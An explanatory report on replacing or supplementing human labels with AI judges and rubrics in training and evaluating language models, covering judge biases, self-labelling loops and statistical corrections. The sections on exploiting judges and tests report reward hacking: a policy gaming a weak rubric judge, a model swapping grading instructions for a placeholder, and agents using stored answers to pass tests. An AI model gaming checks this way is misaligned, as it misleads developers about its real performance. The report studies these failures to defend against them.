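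With verifiable rewards, people choose the questions and supply the answers and tests. DeepSeek automated part of this work too. For several thousand competition problems, one of its models wrote programs that generated possible tests. The researchers used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, then kept the remaining tests that caught faulty submissions. DeepSeek's report covers only its own model from early 2025, so it doesn't show how much human labelling other laboratories still use.

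### Grading criteria written by experts

A medical question rarely has one answer that a program can match. A developer can instead attach a list of criteria to each prompt, often called a rubric, and have an LLM judge decide whether the answer meets each one. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe, some criteria name things the answer should do and others name things it should avoid. Each has a weight, and the reward is

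$$R = \frac{\text{weight of good criteria met} + \text{weight of bad criteria avoided}}{\text{total weight}}$$

Suppose a user asks about chest pain. The list gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for advising against driving, and 4 for not recommending a drug without asking about allergies. An answer that advises calling an ambulance, doesn't mention driving, and recommends no drug gets 9/12, or 0.75. Adding the advice against driving would raise the score to 1. If the answer then also recommended a drug without asking about allergies, the score would fall to 8/12, or 0.67. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a verifiable reward is the simplest case of this method, a list with one criterion that a program can check.

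Developers pay experts to write such lists. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a test with 5,000 medical conversations, and there are similar tests for law, finance and consulting. Developers also use experts' criteria in training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes how such criteria were used as rewards to train models with 4 to 235 billion parameters to follow complex instructions. The models improved on tests of AI agents too, though these tests had not been part of training. Another study in the survey used verifiable rewards for questions with fixed answers and criteria for open-ended ones, and the combination worked better than either alone.

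Writing criteria uses an expert's time more efficiently than ordinary labelling, because a criterion can score every answer that the policy gives to a prompt, including kinds of answer the expert never saw, while a label covers only one pair of answers. However, models now also write many of the criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models propose criteria for each prompt, and a further step merges them into one list. A program checks whatever it can, such as a time or the letter of a multiple-choice option, and a judge decides the rest.

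### The case for automation

Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling a pair of summaries cost $0.06 with an AI and $0.67 with a human, at 2023 prices. At those rates, 100,000 labels would cost $6,000 with an AI and $67,000 with humans. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI judge. Human experts would cost more.

Speed matters even more when training uses the policy's latest answers. R1-Zero's training used 512 answers per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Grading them at a minute each would take one person about 44 years of full-time work. An automatic check or an LLM judge can score new answers at every step, which largely avoids offline training's problem of outdated pairs.

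Automation also makes it easier for developers to change the behaviour they train for. When Anthropic decided that its models should explain their refusals, its existing human labels still favoured evasive answers, and replacing them would have meant hiring people to compare thousands of pairs of answers again. With AI labels, the developer can rewrite a principle and rerun the judge model. A fixed automatic check also normally gives the same verdict on the same answer, while human annotators often disagree.

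Replacing annotators can also reduce workers' exposure to harmful text. To collect harm labels, Anthropic had paid annotators to bait a model into producing harmful text and then choose between its replies. Constitutional AI reused prompts from that work, but no annotator had to label the 182,831 new pairs of answers. People still read some harmful text in the final tests, which included 8,135 human comparisons of harmlessness.

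### Position, length and style

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats AI labels as a cheap estimate of the choices people would make. Random errors in the estimate partly cancel over many labels, but if the errors consistently favour a particular kind of answer, the model being trained can learn to exploit that preference.

Lee and colleagues measured one such preference, for a summary's position, by showing judges the same two summaries in both orders. The largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs. The smallest did so in 56%, nearly always choosing the second. Averaging the two orders corrects for this. If a judge gives summary A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the averaged label is 55%. But when position decided both choices, averaging mostly produces near-ties, which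 give the reward model little information about quality.

People, like models, tend to favour longer answers. The policies trained on human and AI labels both wrote summaries about a quarter longer than the starting model's, and adjusting for length cut their win rates by 12 points each. DeepSeek tried to keep this preference out of its helpfulness reward model by making the chosen and rejected answers similar in length.

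A judge may also prefer answers in its own style. That preference is hard to distinguish from a judgement of quality when one model both labels the training data and grades the result, as GPT-4 did for Zephyr. Lee and colleagues' main results avoid the problem because people did the grading. More generally, Wahi (2026) reports in *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE IS NOT AN ORACLE* that LLM judges of code gave too much credit for tidy structure, good names and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the program runs.

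### Information the judge doesn't have

Some errors cannot be detected from the answer alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information, although one of them gave a price per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate attempts, but it found the error once it could read the passages.

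A more capable judge did not make up for missing source documents. On one dataset, the best judge without the documents had an F1 score of 0.217, while a mid-priced judge with them scored 0.336. F1 combines the share of real errors a judge finds with the share of its complaints that are right. A policy trained on the verdicts of a judge without the documents can receive a high reward for confident answers that contradict the documents.

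### Exploiting judges and tests

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that sells training data, studied how a policy learns to exploit a judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with one of two judges checking its answers against lists of criteria. GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper judge, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of each. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly satisfied according to the policy's judge were rejected by all three panel members.

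| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The policy trained with the weaker judge kept earning higher rewards while the panel's scores levelled off. On HealthBench, the panel's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, but they were of much the same kinds. Both judges gave credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, for points an answer only hinted at, and for text on the right topic that did not make the required claim. A second judge can therefore miss some of the first one's errors even when it is much more accurate.

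A model in training can also exploit the criteria themselves. One model was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge. When the panel used the criteria, it preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts, but without them it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the answers had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, because listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it might mislead.

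Most of these criteria came from an automated collection, so experts might have written better ones. However, HealthBench's physician-written criteria also put 76% of their weight on things a response should include. The panel could be wrong too, since it consists of models. The researchers also ran each configuration only once.

Programs that check answers can fail just as badly. Wahi ran systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions to improve a score. In one case, the second model rated qualities of code from 1 to 5, and the score measured how close its ratings were to reference ratings. The first model replaced all the grading instructions with a placeholder. The second model then produced text without any ratings, and the checking program silently filled in a 3 for every quality. Because 3 was closer to the average reference rating than the second model's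 original ratings were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the placeholder. In another case, agents found stored copies of the answers and passed every test, although their true success rate was 68%.

### Stronger judges and firmer checks

Mahmoud and colleagues' results support using stronger judges. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel's rating of overall quality fell about half as much on medical questions as with GPT-4o-mini, and less than a fifth as much on science. Running a strong judge on every answer costs more, so *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast reward model for most pairs and sends only the uncertain ones to a strong judge. This worked much better than sending the same number at random. But, like uncertainty sampling, it doesn't send the strong judge any pairs on which the reward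 model is confident and wrong.

Using several judges helps less when they share errors, as the ten judges in Hossain and colleagues' study did. Giving a judge the source documents may help more, and it need not be expensive. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source could still find 98% of the errors it could find with the whole text.

Wahi recommends letting fixed rules overrule the judge. His system keeps a proposed change only if it passes both mechanical checks and an LLM review and does not lower the measured success rate. Agents work in isolated environments where they can't find the answers. The tests include some cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score reveals cheating. These measures directly address the stolen answers and the empty instructions, but they depend on correct reference labels. When a loading error reversed some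 human decisions about contracts, the system deleted correct rules to match the reversed decisions. Wahi's evidence also comes from small test sets of 9 to 100 cases each.

Developers can also stop training before exploitation goes too far. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the policy the criteria, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were when the criteria were hidden. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, so developers could have used it to decide when to stop, without needing the panel. They could not have used the training judge's score this way when that judge was weak.

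### Models that label their own outputs

Automation is most complete when a model writes answers, judges them and learns from its own judgments. This loop can work if the model recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. The loop can also make rare good answers more common, or make behaviour the model has already learned more consistent.

A simple calculation shows how errors can grow as well. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly with probability p, and has the same chance of choosing the right answer when one of two is right. In each round it writes two answers, keeps the one it prefers, and learns to answer as well as the answers it kept. Both answers are right with probability p², and one is right with probability 2p(1 − p), so its new accuracy is

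$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,p = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

| Accuracy at the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 72% | 80% |
| 40% | 35% | 28% | 20% |

Training moves the model further towards the answers it already tends to give. If four-fifths of the questions are of the first type, overall accuracy rises from 56% to 68% in three rounds, and a developer who sees only that figure will not notice that accuracy on the second type has fallen. If the second type consists of harmful requests that the model tends to misclassify as harmless, the loop makes the model less safe. An outside check that chose correctly 70% of the time would raise accuracy on the second type from 40% to about 50% in one round. R1-Zero's training used outside information of this kind, in the form of known answers and tests, although nobody graded its outputs.

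Lee and colleagues tested self-labelling in actual training. For helpful dialogue, the same small PaLM 2 model served as the judge and as the policy's starting point. People preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's 66% of the time, so a model can improve by training on its own judgements. But the judge stayed fixed while the policy changed, so the judge's errors could not grow from round to round as they do in the calculation. People also helped select the final policy by looking at about a dozen examples.

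Anthropic found similar evidence when it had a model criticise and revise its own answers. Each revision scored higher for harmlessness on a reward model trained on human labels, but helpfulness scores fell. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revised answers were usually less harmful than the originals.

Kumar and colleagues observed errors accumulating over several rounds. A model revised its answers using a judge's reports, and a program checked how many of the user's requirements each revision met. The initial answers met 84% of them. With a judge that couldn't see the task, this fell to 70%, worsening with each round. Telling the model to revise without giving it a report raised the figure to 87%. A judge that saw the request but not the detailed requirements lowered the figure nearly as much as one that saw neither. On arithmetic problems, the loss was too small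 to distinguish from chance.

The experiment changed the answers but not the model's parameters, so training might turn out differently. The researchers also wrote down numerical predictions before their experiments, and only 32 of the 81 they tested came true. The best result in the revision experiment came when an outside program gave the model an accurate list of the requirements it had missed, and its answers then met 90% of them.

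## What human labels add when models can also label

When a model can label an answer for a few cents, paying people is worthwhile only if their labels do something the model's can't. Human labels can be used in training, where they change the model, or in a test, where they measure how often the model or its judge is wrong. Training can work despite a good deal of error in the labels, as the Google comparison of human and AI feedback showed. Errors matter more in a test, because if a judge misses the same kind of harmful answer every time, the reported rate of harm will be too low, and nothing later in the process will correct it.

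### Predicting which pairs need a person

A developer who can't afford human labels for every pair could send people a random share and let a model label the rest. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, tried to improve on this with a system called HyPER, which predicts what mixture of human and AI labels will train the best reward model. It works in five steps:

1. Collect two labels for every pair in a dataset, one from a person and one from a model. The researchers built a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, called MultiPref, with labels from crowd workers and GPT-4.
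2. Make many mixed versions of the dataset, each using the human label for some pairs and GPT-4's for the rest.
3. Train a reward model on each version and record its score on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers.
4. Fit a formula that predicts this score from the kinds of pairs that people labelled, such as the number with long prompts or with two very similar answers.
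5. For a new dataset, draw up candidate mixtures, predict the score of each without training anything, and use the best one.

The formula is quadratic, so it can represent a benefit that shrinks and then reverses. Suppose, for example, that the predicted score is 70 + 4x − 0.5x², where x is the number of complex prompts sent to people, in thousands. The score peaks at 78 with 4,000 prompts and falls back to 70 with 8,000. Extra human labels can lower the score if people make more mistakes than the model on some of the pairs.

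The chosen mixtures scored 7 to 13% higher on RewardBench than either human or AI labels alone. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024), a shorter account of the project, reports that a mixture with about 37% human labels beat the fully human version of MultiPref. The method also worked on datasets that the formula had not been fitted to. But the gain was only 2 to 3% when the researchers used the reward models to choose the best of several sampled answers on other benchmarks.

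This smaller gain is probably the better guide to practical value, because HyPER picks mixtures by their predicted score on RewardBench, the same test used to grade the result. Raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 also did not reliably improve results on newer tests in a comparison of 31 open reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). HyPER's savings begin only with the second dataset, because fitting its formula took human labels for all of MultiPref.

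Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concern or moderate complexity. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a person and that very complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the model. A request for bomb-making instructions is simple because almost any judge will prefer the refusal. The retired man's letter to his bank seems closer to the middle of the range. A developer who selected pairs by the model's uncertainty would send people some that they can't judge either. The middle of the range also depends on what the crowd workers were able to judge, so a developer who hired doctors or lawyers might find that human labels help most on harder prompts.

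### Human labels as examples for a model

HyPER uses each human label for one pair. Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, made each human label influence many others. They started with 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, whose labels were of very uneven quality, and ran eight rounds of the following procedure:

1. Annotators check a set of pairs under a strict protocol. They may use search engines and AI models, but they have to make the final decision themselves.
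2. A reward model trains on pairs that AI models have labelled, and the researchers test it on the pairs that people have checked.
3. For each checked pair, the system looks for similar pairs that still need checking. It takes eight if the reward model got the checked pair wrong, four if it was right with a probability of 0.6, and one if it was right with a probability of 0.9.
4. Several AI models label these new pairs. For each one, their instructions include up to eight similar pairs with the annotators' decisions.

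Two reward models then filtered the tens of millions of remaining pairs without further human work. One was the best model from the eight rounds, and the other had trained only on human-checked pairs.

Step 3 can follow up a confident error, but only if the human-checked pairs contain at least one example of it.

Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total, while the final dataset has 26 million pairs. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70.

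The researchers measured what the annotators contributed by running several versions of one round and comparing the resulting reward models' average scores on public benchmarks. Pairs filtered by AI models alone improved the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while pairs filtered by people improved it by 2.3 points.

In a related experiment, the gain depended heavily on what the annotators had to work with. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. Adding notes on what a good answer to that prompt should contain raised it to 72.1, and adding search engines, AI models and the rest of the protocol raised it to 74.2. The first group worked much like ordinary crowd workers, and their labels added little more than the AI models' labels had.

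Over all eight rounds, the version with human guidance reached 79.0 and the version without it reached 74.2. The gap was wider, at 83.0 to 74.5, when the researchers also reversed the labels the process had judged wrong and trained on those pairs. This is good evidence that human labels helped, because the benchmarks are independent of the team's own labels. But the result may not hold for stronger AI models, since Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to run the most capable reasoning models over the whole dataset.

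Another of their results points to the same limitation. A combined vote of all the project's AI models averaged 86.0 on the benchmark questions, about the same as the best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs (85.8). The vote was clearly better on questions with a correct answer (89.6 to 83.4), while the reward model was slightly better at predicting which answers real users had preferred (77.3 to 75.7). Human labels may therefore add less about facts than about what people want, which models can misjudge. For instance, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Good to Be Real?* that models asked for more engaging answers added explicit reasoning, while the answers that gained most votes on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit stood out more for emotion and expression.

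### Who made the reference labels

Liu and colleagues also measured how often different labelling methods agreed with reference labels. They divided the pairs into objective ones, such as questions of fact or code, and subjective ones.

| Who labelled the pairs | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
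| AI models guided by people | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-checked pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

The last row is weaker evidence than it seems that guided models label better than people, because the reference labels came from the project's own annotators, who included some of the paper's authors. These annotators had worked with search engines and AI models, and they followed notes that AI models had drafted and people had edited.

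People without tools therefore had to match the decisions of people with tools. The guided models also had an advantage, because their examples came from the same collection of labels used to grade them, so they could learn the team's habits as well as its better judgements. On subjective pairs, there may be little to learn besides those habits. If an AI model misled an annotator about a fact, other models that made the same mistake would be marked correct.

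The table is good evidence that models can learn to reproduce the decisions of a small, careful team. To show that models judge better than people, the researchers would need reference labels from experts who had no part in the project and did not use the same models.

### Whose preferences to ask about

A small team following one protocol produces consistent labels, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such labels may miss minority preferences. AI labels can have the same weakness, because a model that predicts what different people would prefer will be more accurate for some than for others, and a good average can hide the poor predictions.

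Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, treat this as a problem of sharing out a limited number of human labels. In their method, a model reads a person's profile and predicts which of two answers that person would choose. Each person has a score, U, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels recorded for them. Asking the person about a comparison reduces the error on that comparison to zero. At each step, the method picks the comparison with the largest value of

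$$s \times w \times (U + 0.5)^{\rho - 1}$$

where s is the error that a human label would be expected to remove, w is a weight that the developer can raise for a chosen group, and ρ sets how much the method favours people whom the model predicts badly.

The model's error on an example is unknown until a human labels it, so the method estimates the error by comparing the model's prediction with those of three larger models. If the model gives the first answer a 90% chance and the larger models average 30%, the expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9², or 0.57. If all the models predict 90%, it is 0.09. A prediction of 50% always gives 0.25, so the method prioritises a confident prediction that differs sharply from the larger models' average over an uncertain one. It finds confident errors only where the larger models are more accurate.

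When ρ is 1, the same improvement counts equally for everyone. When ρ is −5, the value the researchers tested, an improvement for someone with a score of 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as the same improvement for someone with a score of 0.9.

The experiments used human labels for 20% of the comparisons and AI labels for the rest, then trained policies on this mixture with DPO. Replacing every AI label with a true label improved predictions of people's preferences, and the mixture achieved 75 to 86% of that improvement. Choosing comparisons for human labelling by uncertainty, with the same priorities and number of labels, achieved only 40 to 49%.

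The researchers favoured a randomly chosen tenth of the people by doubling their weight. With ρ at 1, this group received over a third of the human labels and its average score rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, while the average for the whole population fell. Keeping the doubled weight but setting ρ to −5 reduced the group's gain to about 4 points and almost eliminated the loss to everyone else.

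These differences nearly disappeared after training. On the two datasets where the researchers compared four settings of w and ρ, the trained policies' scores for people in the training data differed by at most 0.13 points. Choosing by this method instead of at random made a difference of at least 0.37 points. Finding the model's errors therefore mattered more in these experiments than deciding whose errors came first, though a stronger priority or a group with more distinctive views might have a larger effect.

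The "human" labels in the main experiments came from existing datasets rather than from real people answering the questions. The labels used for training recorded synthetic preferences of invented people, whose answers may be more consistent than real ones. In a small test, 13 people ranked the trained policies' answers by how well they suited a given profile. The policy with 20% human labels had about the same average rank as the one with true labels throughout (2.30 and 2.31, where 1 is best), but it ranked first less often (27% against 38%).

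### Bias and noise in a safety test

The 0.13-point differences are a reminder that a developer has to measure a model after training it, using human labels kept out of training.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful, and a developer wants to estimate this rate. With 400 randomly chosen answers and accurate human labels, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{400}} = 0.015$$

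or 1.5 percentage points. The estimate will usually fall between 7% and 13%. This error is noise, and it shrinks as the number of labels grows. Now suppose that an LLM judge misses 30% of the harmful answers and never raises a false alarm. It will report about 7% however many answers it labels. This error is bias, and more labels only make the developer more certain of the wrong figure. The table combines both kinds of error into a typical (root-mean-square) error:

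| Number of labels | Accurate human labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 3.9 points |
| 400 | 1.5 points | 3.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 3.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 points | 3.0 points |

A hundred accurate human labels are therefore as good as a million from this judge. Yet the judge agrees with people on 97% of answers, a rate most developers would probably consider excellent.

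A biased judge can still rank models correctly if its bias is the same for each one, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) explains why this is unsafe to assume. If a judge agrees with the truth on a share r of answers, its bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction and can differ between models. With 97% agreement, the judge might underrate harm by 3 points in one model and overrate it by 3 in another, so only a gap of more than 6 points guarantees the right order. For models that are 2 points apart, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on both.

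A judge's mistakes can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. If the developer grades both models against the judge's answers, model A scores 95, because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes. Model B shares only 5 and scores 85, even though it answered 10 more questions correctly than model A.

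Real judges were less extreme than this. Dorner and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 grade ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The judge, whose own accuracy on the test was 79%, badly distorted the ranking but did not reverse it.

### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

A developer can combine the two kinds of label. People label a small random sample, and the judge labels the same sample and a much larger one. The developer can then use the differences between the human and judge labels on the small sample to correct for the judge's bias on the larger one. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

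In the example, suppose people mark 42 of the 400 answers as harmful, or 10.5%. The judge marks 30 of the same answers, or 7.5%, but only 7.0% of another 100,000. The human sample seems to have contained slightly more harmful answers than usual by chance, so the developer lowers the human estimate by half a percentage point, to 10.0%. The judge's bias cancels out because it affects both of its figures equally.

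In statistics, the judge's label is a control variate, a cheap quantity that moves with the expensive one and has an average that the developer can find precisely. If ρ now stands for the correlation between human and judge labels, the judge's labels account for a share ρ² of the variation in the human ones. With unlimited judge labels, that share no longer contributes any noise. The number of human labels needed for a given precision then falls to

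$$1 - \rho^2$$

of the original number. At a correlation of 0.6, this is 0.64, so 640 human labels do the work of 1,000. If the developer has only as many extra judge labels as human labels, the number falls only to 820. The best version of the method scales the correction down when the judge is weak, so even a useless judge does no harm apart from its cost.

The judge in the example has a correlation of about 0.82 with the human labels. It reduces the number needed to 32%, which is a large saving for a judge that was so misleading by itself. The saving depends on how common harm is, however. The next table keeps the judge's miss rate at 30%, adds a false alarm on 1% of harmless answers, and makes the model safer:

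| Answers that are harmful | Judge's agreement with people | Human labels still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.1% | 41% |
| 1% | 98.7% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 96% |

As harmful answers become rarer, the judge agrees with people more often but loses almost all its value. When they are rarest, most of the answers it marks as harmful are false alarms, so its labels do little to identify the harmful ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that high agreement does not guarantee any saving in human labels, even if the judge's errors cancel out. A developer has to measure the correlation between the judge's labels and human ones, which itself requires human labels.

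### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, which is usually the case when a new model outperforms all earlier ones. Any such correction can then at best halve the number of human labels needed, even if the judge labels an unlimited number of answers.

An example shows where the half comes from. Suppose a model fails on 10 questions out of 100, and the judge also makes 10 mistakes. The most useful such judge marks all 10 failures as wrong, along with 10 correct answers. An unmarked answer is certainly correct, but a marked one has a 50% chance of being a failure. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the total variance over 100 answers is 100 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 9, before judging. After judging, only the 20 marked answers are uncertain, and the total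 variance is 20 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5. The developer therefore still needs 5/9 of the original human labels, or 56%. If the model fails once in 100 questions and the judge makes one mistake, the figure is 51%, and it approaches 50% as failures become rarer. A judge that missed some failures instead of raising false alarms would save fewer labels.

According to the proof, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can at best reduce the human labels needed to a quarter. In the first row of the last table, the judge makes 3.9 mistakes per 100 answers and the model gives 10 harmful ones, so the limit of one half doesn't apply. In the other two rows, the judge makes more mistakes than the model. A judge that is accurate enough for today's model can therefore lose much of its value as the model gets safer.

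The researchers compared human and judge labels on MMLU and on MT-Bench, where experts had chosen between two models' answers. Judge labels could have replaced fewer than half of the human labels in nearly every case, including some in which the judge was stronger than the model it graded. The exception was when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The researchers note that earlier applications of these corrections rarely saved more than a third of the human labels.

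The models in these experiments are from 2024 or before, but the proof doesn't depend on a particular model. It does depend on several assumptions:

- Every answer has a score of 0 or 1, such as safe or unsafe, and so does the judge's verdict. For a judge that gives probabilities, the researchers prove a similar limit, but only for the standard correction.
- The human-labelled answers are a random sample, with every answer equally likely to be chosen.
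- The method has to be unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero.
- The method uses only the two sets of labels, without modelling how the judge's errors depend on the prompt.
- The human labels are the truth.

Developers can sometimes avoid the limit by departing from these conditions. For example, they can divide the answers into groups and sample each group separately, although this rarely saved more than half of the labels in the researchers' tests of leading models. They can also look for tasks that are much easier to judge than to do. Checking whether an answer contains a working password is easier than breaking into a system to find it, so a weak judge may be more accurate at checking than a strong model is at breaking in.

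Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem also applies to any other cheap source of labels, including crowd workers with poor instructions. If crowd workers are less accurate than the model they are grading, their labels can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. A label isn't accurate just because a person gave it, and people sometimes give different answers to the same question.

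This theorem is about evaluation and doesn't limit how many human labels AI feedback can replace in training. A developer trains a model to improve its behaviour, which doesn't require an unbiased estimate. Constitutional AI doesn't contradict the theorem, because Anthropic dropped human harm labels only from training and kept them for the final tests.

### Using bounds on the judge's errors

A developer can also get around the limit by accepting a little bias in exchange for less noise. If the developer knew that a judge missed exactly 30% of harmful answers and raised no false alarms, a reported rate of 7% would imply a true rate of 0.07/0.7, or 10%, and no human labels would be needed. Nobody knows a judge's error rates exactly, but an approximate range can still help.

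*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates three numbers together: the model's failure rate, the share of failures that the judge catches, and the share of good answers that it wrongly marks as failures. The method chooses the values that make the human and judge labels most probable, but lets the judge's two rates vary only within ranges set from the human-labelled sample. If people find 40 harmful answers in a sample of 400 and the judge catches 28 of them, its true catch rate is probably near 70%, and the method ignores values far from that. More human labels narrow the ranges.

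Wrong bounds bring back the problem the human labels were meant to solve. If the developer assumed that the judge missed exactly 20% of harmful answers when it missed 30%, the estimate would settle near 8.75% instead of the true 10%, however many answers the judge labelled. The false alarm rate matters more when harm is rare. If 1% of answers are harmful and the judge misses 30% of them but wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it flags 1.69% of all answers. A developer who assumed no false alarms would estimate that 2.4% of answers were harmful, more than twice the true figure.

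Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from a language model. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of methods that combine human and judge labels without bounds. A version that grouped the answers by the judge's confidence and set separate bounds for each group lowered the error by up to about 30%. Mean squared error normally falls in proportion to the number of labels, so these gains are equivalent to having roughly 10% and 40% more human labels. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. The mathematical analysis covers fixed error rates but not ranges estimated from labels that the method then reuses, so the evidence for the practical version comes from the experiments.

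## When human labels mislead

Correcting an LLM judge with human labels works only if those labels are right. A label can be wrong because the annotator had no real judgement to record, let a machine decide, or judged sincerely but made a mistake. These errors look identical in a dataset, which contains only choices and numbers, but they need different remedies. Buying more labels corrects only some of them.

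### Answers with no judgement behind them

People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers were often only weakly related. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some of the labels used in RLHF are of this kind. They divide labels into four types:

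| Type | What lies behind the label | Scores one person gave the same answer | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, but the task demands an answer | 10, 50 and 100 for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Ask the question better |
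| Measurement artefact | A misreading or a confusing task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's question | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a settled one | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement | Use in training |

They propose four tests of consistency to tell these types apart. A developer can show an annotator the same item again later, reword it, swap the order of the two answers, or ask about different items that involve the same value. A real preference should mostly stay the same across these changes. But a label can pass all four tests and still not be valid. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will be consistent, but they will be answering different questions.

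In most preference datasets, no one judges the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets that allow at least some comparisons. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers out of 100, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harm. The researchers counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone scored the same answer to the same prompt inconsistently. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference. In PluriHarms, they looked at three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. A person's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request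 for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

It is unclear how common such inconsistency is. In the paper's main table, the rate is 19.9% of 683 similar pairs in PRISM, but in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold it is 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. The main figure for PluriHarms, 35.7%, includes four pairs of prompts that differ in substance. In one of these pairs, one prompt is about winning the trust of children under 12 and the other is about winning the trust of teenagers, and a careful person might well score them differently. A stricter count that allows for such differences gives 11.6%.

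### Whether inconsistency means there is no preference

An annotator who gives different answers to the same question may still have a preference. Suppose someone weakly prefers answer A and chooses it 75% of the time. Asked twice, this person gives different answers with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%. Someone who chooses at random does so 50% of the time, so one changed answer is only weak evidence that an annotator has no preference. Even over 20 repeated items, the weak preference produces 7.5 changes on average and random choice produces 10, and chance can easily move either number by two or three.

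Weak preferences are useful when many are combined. If five people each choose A with probability 0.75, the majority chooses A about 90% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on weak preferences can be defensible. They are concerned about labels that reflect no preference, or that follow features a model should not learn, such as wording.

Context can also explain some of the changes. PRISM's participants scored competing answers side by side, so the same greeting might deserve a lower score next to a better one. A reply such as "Yes, I think it would be best to change the topic" might be sensible in one conversation and evasive in another. The researchers say that their classification needed interpretation, and it is also partly circular. They classified every inconsistent score for a greeting or similar small talk as a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a plausible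 preference about such content, then treated the strong link between content and classification as support for their scheme.

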